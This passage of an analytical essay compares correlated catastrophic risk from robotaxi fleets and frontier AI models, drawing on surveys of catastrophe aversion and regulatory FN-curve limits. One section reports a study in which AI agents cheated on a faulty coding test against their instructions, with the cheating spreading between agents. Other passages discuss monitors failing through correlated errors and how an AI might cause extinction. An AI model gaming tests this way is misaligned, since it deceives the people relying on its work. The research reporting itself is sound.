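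Shared software also makes repairs faster. The day one empty car encountered the flood, Waymo restricted where and when its whole fleet could drive, whereas a lesson one human driver learns doesn't automatically reach the others. But a repair can also fail across the whole fleet. Waymo finished updating its cars for construction zones on 29 June, but they were entering closed freeway lanes again in October and November. California then banned them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Regulators have similar doubts about an earlier update meant to stop the cars from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had installed the update.

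An attacker could deliberately supply the missing trigger. In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a Jeep Cherokee's mobile internet connection to take control of it on a highway, while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving. Nobody was hurt, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The demonstration involved one car, so it didn't prove that anyone could crash thousands at once. But it matters for the worst case, because the robotaxis in Wuhan and San Francisco failed by stopping, and an attacker could try to make them do something else.

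Ordinary crashes still look much as premise 1 describes them. Waymo's latest safety record, published in September 2026, covers 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, and in 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. The first figure means about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The record is weaker evidence about deaths, because at the average American rate human drivers would have killed only about three people over that distance. It provides almost no evidence about shared failures, because a fleet with a fault that appears once in ten years would have an excellent record until then.

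### How large could a fleet-wide disaster be?

Nobody has seen a deadly fleet-wide failure, so the best available estimate multiplies the number of moving vehicles by the share that fail and the deaths each failure causes. Suppose a third of the million-vehicle fleet is moving when a bad update takes effect, a tenth of those cars fail dangerously, and one failure in ten kills someone. About 3,300 people would die. If an attacker made every moving car crash and each crash killed one person, about 330,000 would die. These inputs are invented, but they show that the number of moving cars and the deaths per car limit the total. Waymo's 4,488 cars could kill about 9,000 people if all were moving and each killed two, which is close to the most deaths they could directly cause.

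A vehicle can directly kill only the people inside it or near it, so the toll from a fault depends on how many vehicles share it and how fast the operator reacts. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service during the blackout, which would have been far too slow if the cars had been speeding up instead of standing still. Competition between carmakers helps because companies that write their own software are less likely to share a bug, although their cars may still rely on the same phone network.

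None of these limits is permanent. If one company's software drove 100 million cars, the two calculations above would give 330,000 and 33 million deaths. A regulator that wanted to keep premise 1 true could require companies to send updates to a small part of the fleet first, or to have a way to stop the cars that doesn't depend on the system that failed. The EU's figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour requires neither, because it only limits an average.

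### How frontier models could fail together

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a company trains once and then runs in many copies. Every copy shares any weakness in the weights, just as every Waymo car had the flood defect. But what triggers a model's weakness can spread more easily than a flood, because if someone finds wording that gets past the model's safeguards and posts it online, anyone can try it on any copy within hours.

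Correlated mistakes also weaken a common safeguard, in which one copy of a model checks the work of another. Suppose each copy makes a dangerous mistake 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, both copies fail together once in 10,000 tasks. If the correlation between them is 0.5, they fail together about once in 200, so the check only halves the failure rate instead of reducing it a hundredfold. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. They recommend methods that model the dependence explicitly, but there is little historical data to put into them.

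AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also become correlated by watching each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents from one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

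In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% after the first round to 30% three rounds later. The agents' weights never changed, so their behaviour was correlated because of what they could see and not only because they were copies of each other.

There are good reasons not to treat this as a model of an AI disaster. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, the cheating rate was 12% after the same number of rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. One of the six commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, so behaviour in a team of different models would be less correlated than in a team of copies. The experiments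 are strong evidence that misbehaviour can spread between agents, but they don't show how much damage it could do, because cheating on a coding test hurts nobody.

The fourth route does not require a faulty model. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed as long as the methods have. The harm would be correlated because many organisations rely on the same few algorithms, and an attacker who knew how to exploit such a flaw could use it against all of them.

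The two companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods, and they reported the weaknesses to the US government before announcing them. A newer set of US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, doesn't share the weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their systems to it by the middle of 2027. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described even less serious discoveries: attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. But two laboratories reached the December results separately, which suggests that a third could too, and not every laboratory would tell a government first.

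Of the four routes, this one best supports premise 2, because it involves a real AI discovery and cryptography that many people rely on, including people who never use the model. But it doesn't show that mass deaths would follow. Broken cryptography could expose bank records or let an intruder into a hospital's network, and the number of deaths would depend on what the hospital can do without its computers.

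### The ordinary harms of frontier models

Most of what goes wrong with frontier models is nothing like this. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) listed hospitals and water treatment plants among the expected targets. In November, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was seeing "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen.

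Frontier AI accidents also happen one at a time. In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Like road crashes, harms like these are frequent and mostly affect one victim at a time, and insurers or regulators can count and track them. They aren't fully independent, because many attackers use the same few models and a new method can spread quickly among them. But if frontier models posed only the risk of such intrusions, regulating them wouldn't require catastrophe aversion. The case for treating them differently from vehicles depends on rare, extreme events.

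### How likely is civilisation-scale harm?

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe come from surveys because no such catastrophe has happened. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

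People with a good record in forecasting gave much lower numbers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and "superforecasters" (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) debated each other for months. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. Both studies predate the AI models of 2026, and some participants would surely answer differently today.

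The gap between 3% and 0.38% matters less for this argument than it seems to. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 400,000 expected deaths a year, more than 1,300 times the fleet's 300. The figure covers every AI system built this century, so it shouldn't all be attributed to one model released today. Still, the imagined frontier model matched the fleet only because its yearly chance of killing everyone was about 1 in 27 million. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe "very unlikely" might mean one in a thousand this century, which is still far above that level. A sceptic would have to be extraordinarily confident that AI won't cause extinction to put the expected deaths below the fleet's. Surveys can't accurately measure beliefs that extreme, so the calculation shows how much the comparison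 depends on the probability of extinction, but it doesn't establish that probability.

Some sceptics are that confident, or think that putting a number on the risk is a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that a model's capability is different from power over the world. Hospitals, armies and power companies adopt new technology slowly, and they can notice failures and respond. Someone who wants to misuse a model still has to get past non-AI defences, and the defenders can use AI as well. On this view, premise 2 leaves out most of the steps that would have to go wrong before a sudden disaster.

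Another sceptical argument is that killing everyone would be physically difficult. In the RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) considered how an AI might do it with nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. People are numerous, adaptable and scattered over the planet, so the AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, avoid detection and keep itself running without human help. The researchers found this immensely difficult but could not rule it out. The argument is weaker against smaller catastrophes, such as a pandemic that left civilisation standing but killed one person in a hundred, or 82 million people.

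The comparison with nuclear power doesn't settle the matter either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares losing control of an AI system to a reactor meltdown, because both could cause more damage than any company could pay for. But the paper acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear next to those of a meltdown. Engineers can list the ways a reactor's cooling might fail and estimate how likely each is from experience with pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable list for frontier models.

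Events in 2026 have weakened the argument from slow adoption in one respect. Two companies tested their own models and found flaws in cryptography that the whole internet uses, without any outside institution having to adopt anything first. The argument from outside defences has been weakened less. AI-assisted attacks have increased, but the British agency thought ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of them.

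### A difference of kind or of degree?

Vehicle harms and frontier harms can both be correlated, though to different degrees. Robotaxis and frontier models both run as many copies of one piece of software, and both depend on shared infrastructure. Simultaneous failures may even be better documented for robotaxis than for frontier models. Any argument for special rules on correlated harm therefore applies to large vehicle fleets too.

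Size is harder to judge. Kierans and colleagues explain that EU law classes an AI system as "high-risk" if people use it in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring or critical infrastructure, but assigns "systemic risk" to the most capable general-purpose models because of what they can do, whatever their intended use. Treating the difference as one of kind is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the larger harms will happen. A very large fleet of automated vehicles with one shared weakness could kill more people than many of the AI disasters that worry legislators, including any that only just passes California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

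The clearest difference in kind is how the harm spreads. A car has to be near someone to kill them directly, and a fleet-wide failure ends once the cars stop. A pathogen made with a model's help could infect people who had never used AI, and it would keep spreading after the company switched the model off.

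## Do people want one large accident to count for more than many small ones?

When researchers make people choose, most would rather prevent many small accidents than one large one. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 results, published between 1981 and 2012, from studies of choices about risks to other people's lives. Thirteen pointed to this preference, called catastrophe acceptance, three to the opposite, catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed. A government that held frontier models to a stricter limit because of catastrophe aversion would therefore probably not be following public opinion.

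This count is weaker evidence than it looks, and the details of the studies matter more. The choices were necessarily hypothetical. Few participants had practice thinking as a government would, and researchers typically asked them to ignore the cost of safety measures. Most questions involved fewer than 1,000 lives at risk. The count also gives a survey of 22 people the same weight as a survey of several hundred.

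### Studies that found catastrophe acceptance

*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, the 1984 paper by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff that rejected every formula based on the number of deaths alone, reports a survey of several hundred students. Asked whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300, more than 70% chose the single-death accidents. According to Rheinberger and Treich, reducing the large accidents would have meant 10% fewer expected deaths. A catastrophe-neutral person would therefore have chosen to reduce the large accidents, so these students were willing to accept more expected deaths in order to have fewer fatal accidents.

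In 1995, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident would be worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents would be worse. When they had to spend a fixed safety budget on preventing either large or small accidents, 23% chose the large ones. The first question didn't mention probabilities, so difficulty understanding small probabilities can't explain the answers. But some people may have assumed that a railway with 25 fatal accidents must be badly run, while a railway with one might just have been unlucky.

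The exponent of 0.84 used earlier to calculate a limit for frontier models comes from Rheinberger's 2010 experiment on road accidents. Participants chose between safety policies that differed in how often fatal accidents happened and how many people each one killed. With an exponent of 0.84, a crash that kills six people counts for about as much as 4.5 crashes that kill one person each. This preference is fairly mild, but it goes against catastrophe aversion. Abrahamsson and Johansson, who asked about accidents with up to 1,000 deaths, also found that most people's choices implied an exponent below 1.

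Officials may see this differently from the public. Carlsson and colleagues surveyed the Swedish public and public administrators about traffic safety in 2012. The public would rather prevent frequent accidents that each kill one person than large ones. Among the administrators, roughly 40% wanted to prevent the large accidents, 40% wanted to prevent the small ones, and 20% had no preference.

Experiments with money avoid the problem of hypothetical choices, though losing money is very different from dying. Rheinberger and Treich describe a 2014 experiment in which people were willing to pay significantly more to insure against a loss that struck individuals independently than against one that struck everyone together. People seem to mind a loss less when others share it, which is roughly the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

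### The exceptions

One of the three results that favoured catastrophe aversion came from Hubert and colleagues, who questioned 22 high-ranking French public administrators in 1991. They asked what probability of an accident that kills 100 people, or 1,000, would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills 10. A catastrophe-neutral person would say 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, because the expected number of deaths is then one in each case. The administrators gave much lower probabilities, which showed strong catastrophe aversion.

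The sample is tiny, and Rheinberger and Treich caution that the French administrators were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. A local official might worry, for instance, about whether the hospitals could treat everyone. That would be a good reason to fear the consequences of a large accident without giving each death more weight. Still, the administrators had more experience with this kind of decision than the students did, so it would be wrong to ignore them just because there were few of them.

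Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion in 2006 when they asked people how much they would pay to reduce the risks of generating electricity from fossil fuels and nuclear power. The nuclear accidents in their questions could kill between 4,000 and 20,000 people. Participants considered how many people an accident would kill but not how likely it was. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010), Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe this as a common effect of fear, in which people neglect the probability of a sufficiently dreadful outcome and exaggerate the benefits of preventing it.

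Someone who neglects probabilities will look catastrophe averse in a survey, because a one-in-a-million disaster will worry them about as much as a one-in-a-thousand disaster. But a risk limit is a probability, and if people don't distinguish between these two disasters, a regulator can't use their answers to decide which to allow.

The third exception is a thought experiment that Hammerton and colleagues put to 118 people in 1982. In a group of 100, either society sacrifices one unnamed person and the other 99 survive, or each person faces an independent 1 in 100 chance of dying. Both options have one expected death, but the second has a 26% chance of killing two or more people. Of the 118 people asked, 100 approved of the sacrifice. But when Keller and Sarin later repeated the question with 53 people, 42 preferred to have everyone face the risk.

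### Why people answer as they do

Small changes of wording can reverse people's answers. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens to kill 600 people, and the government must choose between two programmes. The first leads to exactly 400 deaths. The second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die, so it risks the larger catastrophe. When the question described the results as deaths, 78% chose the second programme. When it described them as lives saved, 72% chose the first. When Druckman's 2001 version mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the first programme, about halfway between the results for the two one-sided versions. Campaigners on either side could therefore get majority support for their view by choosing how the question is worded.

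Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found in 1997 that as the number of people at risk grew, participants became largely insensitive to how many lives a programme would save. Psychologists call this *psychophysical numbing*, by analogy with the way a candle seems bright in a dark room but hardly noticeable in daylight. It could explain why an accident that kills 1,000 people seems less than ten times as bad as one that kills 100. The effect must be fairly strong, because people often give small probabilities too much weight, which should make rare disasters look worse. Rheinberger and Treich think this bias is more likely to be outweighed by other psychological factors than to be absent from choices about lives.

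Many people also dislike putting one group at greater risk than another, even when doing so would make a very large death toll less likely. Keller and Sarin showed this by asking people to imagine 100 islanders who all need a scarce serum. If a health officer gives everyone the same small dose, each islander has a 10% chance of dying. If the officer gives a double dose to the 50 northerners and nothing to the 50 southerners, the northerners have a 5% chance of dying and the southerners have a 15% chance. The expected number of deaths is ten either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, the more catastrophic option.

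The standard deviation of the death toll is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference nobody would notice, so people's choices don't show that they wanted to risk a catastrophe. The difference in fairness is obvious, and when Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly. The islander example is good evidence that people care about sharing risks equally, but it should probably not count as evidence about large accidents.

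Dread and lack of control may explain why Itaoka's participants and Rheinberger's gave such different answers. Nuclear accidents are rare and frightening, and people who live near a reactor can do little to prevent them. Road accidents are familiar, and drivers feel that they have some control. This contrast mixes two attitudes that Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) separates in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*. One is a dislike of large death tolls, and the other is a dislike of collective fates, where a single event that people have little influence over decides what happens to all of them. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Their risks may be separate, as they are for people with high cholesterol, or there may be a single 1 in 1,000 chance that they all die together. Someone could prefer the separate risks because each person "spins his own wheel of fortune", without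 thinking that a death matters more when other people die too.

A dislike of collective fates seems to apply very well to frontier models, since someone who never uses AI could still die in a disaster it causes. It also applies to automated vehicles, since a robotaxi passenger has given up control to a company's software and a pedestrian never agreed to the arrangement. This dislike could justify strict limits on both technologies, but it doesn't clearly favour stricter limits on frontier models.

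Participants in Rheinberger's study gave another reason when he questioned them afterwards. They thought the authorities should answer for a series of small accidents but saw a rare large accident as a random event. This reasoning is much more plausible for a freak motorway pile-up than for a disaster that experts have publicly warned about for years, so people might judge a catastrophe caused by AI more harshly than a road accident of the same size.

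### From hundreds of deaths to billions

The choices in Rheinberger's survey involved between one and six deaths a year, so applying the exponent of 0.84 to an event that kills everyone means extrapolating to a death toll more than a billion times larger. The resulting limit is not a credible measure of what the public wants. The exponent would apply to extinction only if people's attitudes followed the same curve from a few deaths to billions, and the evidence on numbing and dread gives little reason to expect that.

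A few studies have used larger death tolls. In 1983, Fischhoff varied the possible toll from 100 to 100,000 deaths, and at least 70% of participants chose the gamble over a certain loss each time. Sunstein asked people to rank risks that could kill between 2,000 and 200 million people, and Rheinberger and Treich class the result as catastrophe acceptance. The ranking went against Sunstein's own argument for giving the 200 million deaths priority. These results make it harder to claim that people become catastrophe averse once the death toll is large enough. But even 200 million deaths would leave about 98% of humanity alive, and people might see extinction differently because nobody would be left to recover.

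In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people think extinction is a different kind of loss from smaller catastrophes. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked only the participants who gave this ranking whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans chose the second difference. Most people apparently thought extinction was somewhat worse than the near-extinction of humanity, but not a different kind of loss.

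The result depended heavily on what people had in mind. These were the shares who chose the second difference in the British sample:

| What the participants considered | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
| --- | --- |
| The three outcomes with no further prompt | 23% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% |
| People becoming unable to have children, instead of dying | 47% |
| A reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future | 50% |
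| A promise that the long future would be extremely good | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and forget about the future. Unlike the general public, people who work on reducing extinction risk consistently found extinction uniquely bad.

This experiment is easy to misread as evidence against catastrophe aversion. With the exponent rule, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people has $0.8^\alpha$ times the weight of extinction. The second difference is greater only if

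$$1 - 0.8^\alpha > 0.8^\alpha,$$

which requires an exponent above about 3.1. Even someone with an exponent of 2, which is strongly averse, would agree with the majority. The experiment measures how much people value the future that extinction would prevent, and it says almost nothing about whether they want deaths to count for more when they happen together.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to public priorities. When 185 Americans considered extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing its risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Transport came seventh and car crashes last.

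That ranking gives some support to the view that extinction deserves more attention than road safety, but it doesn't show that people are catastrophe averse. The median American in both groups thought there was a 5% chance of extinction this century, which amounts to about 410 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion. A catastrophe-neutral person who believed that figure would also care more about extinction than about car crashes, and might well rank it higher than sixth.

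Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it became the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. These answers were unstable. In a later American experiment, the median was 20%, but it fell to 9.5% when participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. But participants who lowered their threshold didn't give extinction more priority over other problems, and a short lesson on multiplying probabilities by harms didn't change people's priorities either. People don't seem to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction by calculating expected deaths and giving extra weight to large numbers.

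### What risk from AI would people accept?

A threshold for making something the top priority differs from a limit on what people would tolerate. Someone could put healthcare first and still want the government to ban any AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Recent surveys about AI have mostly measured how worried people are, which is different from both.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that two-thirds of American adults thought the technology likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The figure comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 people. But "significant harm" could mean mass unemployment as well as mass death, and asking about AI without safeguards encourages people to imagine the worst.

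People who worry about a risk don't always make it a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27% said it was likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A voter who is struggling to pay rent may put two other issues first and still care about extinction, so Jain (2026) goes too far in presenting this as indifference in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. This finding is useful for a campaign, but it doesn't measure how much risk people would accept.

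The closest thing to a public risk limit comes from an Australian survey of 933 people, in which 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, contrasts this with expert assessments that put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, as if five Dreamliners crashed every day. These figures are consistent if they compare expected deaths. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) puts aviation deaths at about 150 a year. Multiplying that by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, or about 330 people on each of those planes.

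People who ask for aviation-level safety clearly want AI to be very safe, but their answer is much harder to turn into a number. Aviation's risk is about 1 in 30 million per flight, and a frontier model has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If each person alive faced a 1 in 30 million risk from AI every year, there would be about 270 expected deaths a year, close to the 300 from the imagined vehicle fleet. If the figure applied to every use of a model, and a billion people used one ten times a day, it would allow more than 120,000 deaths a year. Matching aviation's yearly total would allow only 150. The survey can't show which of these limits the Australians had in mind, or whether they would accept a different number of expected deaths if the deaths came one at a time.

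### How far public attitudes can support the argument

Supporters of stricter frontier limits can fairly say that the public thinks governments do too little about extreme risks. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction and should spend 11%. Together with the demand for aviation-level safety, this is a reasonable argument for tightening the present rules, but someone who counts only expected deaths could make the same argument.

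Public opinion gives much less support to the view that each death in a catastrophe should count for more than a death in a car crash. Most of the direct evidence points the other way. A government that copied the public's choices about small accidents would give catastrophes less weight per death and would loosen the limit on frontier models. Perhaps it is right to reject those choices as a product of numbing. But it would be inconsistent to reject them and still trust the public's dread of nuclear accidents without explaining why dread is a more reliable guide.

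Governments also disagree about whether they should follow such attitudes. Linnerooth-Buyer describes a dispute that began in 1976, when New York City banned trucks from carrying large quantities of radioactive material through its streets. The federal Department of Transportation overrode the ban five years later. One study had estimated that the worst credible accident could cause about 1,800 deaths from cancer and had around a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The department argued that the public gave too much weight to large consequences, and that it had no duty to relieve fears it considered unjustified. A district court sided with the city, partly because the department had dismissed public concern, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

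Linnerooth-Buyer thinks that inconsistent answers are a poor reason to exclude the public. Governments respect people's choice of toothpaste without checking whether it is rational, and experts have biases too. Even so, respecting public attitudes requires knowing what they are. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that nobody can decide how safe is safe enough without a trade-off between risk and benefit that society accepts, and that discussions of AI governance have largely left this out. To help fill this gap, a survey could describe two technologies with the same benefits and expected deaths, one that kills people separately and one that could kill everyone at once. It could then ask how much of the benefits people would give up to make each safer.

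## What limits would existing rules for large accidents set for frontier AI?

Governments already have numerical rules for chemical plants, dams and reactors whose accidents could kill many people at once. Extended to AI, the British rule would allow a disaster that kills everyone about once every 820 billion years. The same rule would forbid a company to run more than 33 automated vehicles, so it clearly doesn't work as intended beyond chemical plants.

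### How to read an FN curve

Most of these rules rely on an FN curve, a chart of how often (F) a hazard kills at least N people. TU Delft's *FN Curve*, an exercise for engineering students, describes a hypothetical town near two earthquake faults. Each year, fault A has a 10% chance of causing an earthquake that kills 10 people, and fault B has a 1% chance of causing one that kills 100.

In the town, earthquakes that kill at least 100 people happen 0.01 times a year, and those that kill at least 10 happen 0.11 times a year, because the second figure also includes earthquakes from fault B. The town's curve therefore has a height of 0.11 from one death to 10, 0.01 from 11 deaths to 100, and zero after that. Adding up the heights at every whole number of deaths gives 10 × 0.11 + 90 × 0.01 = 2, which is the town's expected deaths per year.

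An FN criterion line is a limit on the same chart. A risk is tolerable only if its curve stays on or below the line at every N. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives a general formula that amounts to

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}.$$

The constant $C$ is the base point, the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. Dividing $C$ by ten makes the limit ten times stricter for accidents of every size. The power $\alpha$ sets how much rarer larger accidents must be. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the value by ten, so the limit is a straight line with a slope of $-\alpha$.

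With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so its expected deaths stay the same. With a slope of −2, it must be 100 times rarer, so it may cause only a tenth as many expected deaths. Engineers therefore call a slope steeper than −1 averse. For hazards with only one possible death toll, $\alpha$ has the same effect as the aversion exponent. The student exercise uses a base point of 1 and an averse line. If the line's slope is −2, fault A's earthquakes may kill at most 3 people and fault B's at most 10.

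### What regulators have adopted

The British criterion comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers from work. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) calls a risk intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure is based on a political judgement about one place, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after some improvements, it was just tolerable. The criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as one company's chemical site, a pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

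The criterion's legal force is weak. HSE wrote the document to explain its own decisions, not to instruct companies. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use* (O'Donnell, 2009) reports that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the criterion in 2009. Under COMAH, the rules for these sites, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, according to the instructions for inspectors in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Operators were to adopt cheap measures voluntarily, and bigger improvements could wait until old equipment needed replacing. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance, so it is evidence only of how inspectors once treated the criterion.

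British law does enforce a duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The HSE guidance valued preventing one expected death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that operators whose risks were close to intolerable should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. A dangerous site might therefore have to spend more to prevent each expected death than a safe one, even if each of its accidents killed only one person.

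HSE published a single point and no slope. Under the guidance, which assumed a slope of −1 through that point, inspectors were to rely mainly on expected deaths, because researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra weight. O'Donnell, who worked at HSE, describes a review that found little evidence of public aversion to large death tolls as such. People seemed to react to dread, to what an accident revealed about future dangers, and to whether a company or the government was to blame. This fits the survey evidence well, and HSE left aversion out of its calculations.

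The Dutch line for an industrial facility, by contrast, is $0.001/N^2$, according to TU Delft. An accident that kills at least 10 people may therefore happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills at least 100 at most once in 10 million years. Local authorities use the line as a reference point and may accept a risk above it, but they must justify accepting any risk, even one below the line.

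Nuclear regulators usually limit events inside the plant rather than deaths. In the United States, the frequency of damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000 per year, and that of a large release of radioactivity below 1 in a million, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. For large releases, Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, instead lists 1 in 100,000 for the United States and 1 in 10 million for France and Russia. Sources also differ on how binding the American figures are. Behrens and Özcan say operators must demonstrate that they meet these figures, but the regulator, quoted by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, says its safety goals help it judge whether plants need new general requirements.

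Other industries set very different limits for large accidents, so copying them wouldn't give a single limit for frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British body considered a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss agency considered 1 in a billion per year unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, even though both countries are rich and regulate similar kinds of accident.

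### Extending the British point

Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years is an average of 0.01 deaths a year, so the line through the British point with slope −1 is $0.01/N$. The line with slope −2 is $0.5/N^2$. The table gives the highest yearly frequency that these two lines and the Dutch line would allow. None of the regulators intended their criteria to apply to the last two rows.

| Deaths in one event (at least) | British point, slope −1 | British point, slope −2 | Dutch line |
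| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 8.2 billion | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |

Even without catastrophe aversion, the British line would allow an event that kills everyone only once in about 60 times the age of the universe. The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is 40 million times that limit. Even a risk of one in a billion a year would be about 800 times the limit. Taken literally, the rule would stop nearly all frontier development unless people claimed absurd confidence in its safety.

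Much of this strictness comes from the base point rather than from attitudes to catastrophe. The British line starts from 0.01 expected deaths a year, while the earlier neutral limit of once in 27 million years starts from the imagined vehicle fleet's 300. That difference makes the British line 30,000 times stricter.

The fleet's million vehicles have 300 fatal crashes a year, 30,000 times the 0.01 that the same British line allows. A company could meet that limit only by cutting the fleet to 33 vehicles. Human drivers would exceed it by much more. When HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) came out, traffic was killing over 5,000 people a year in Britain, roughly 500,000 times what the line would allow.

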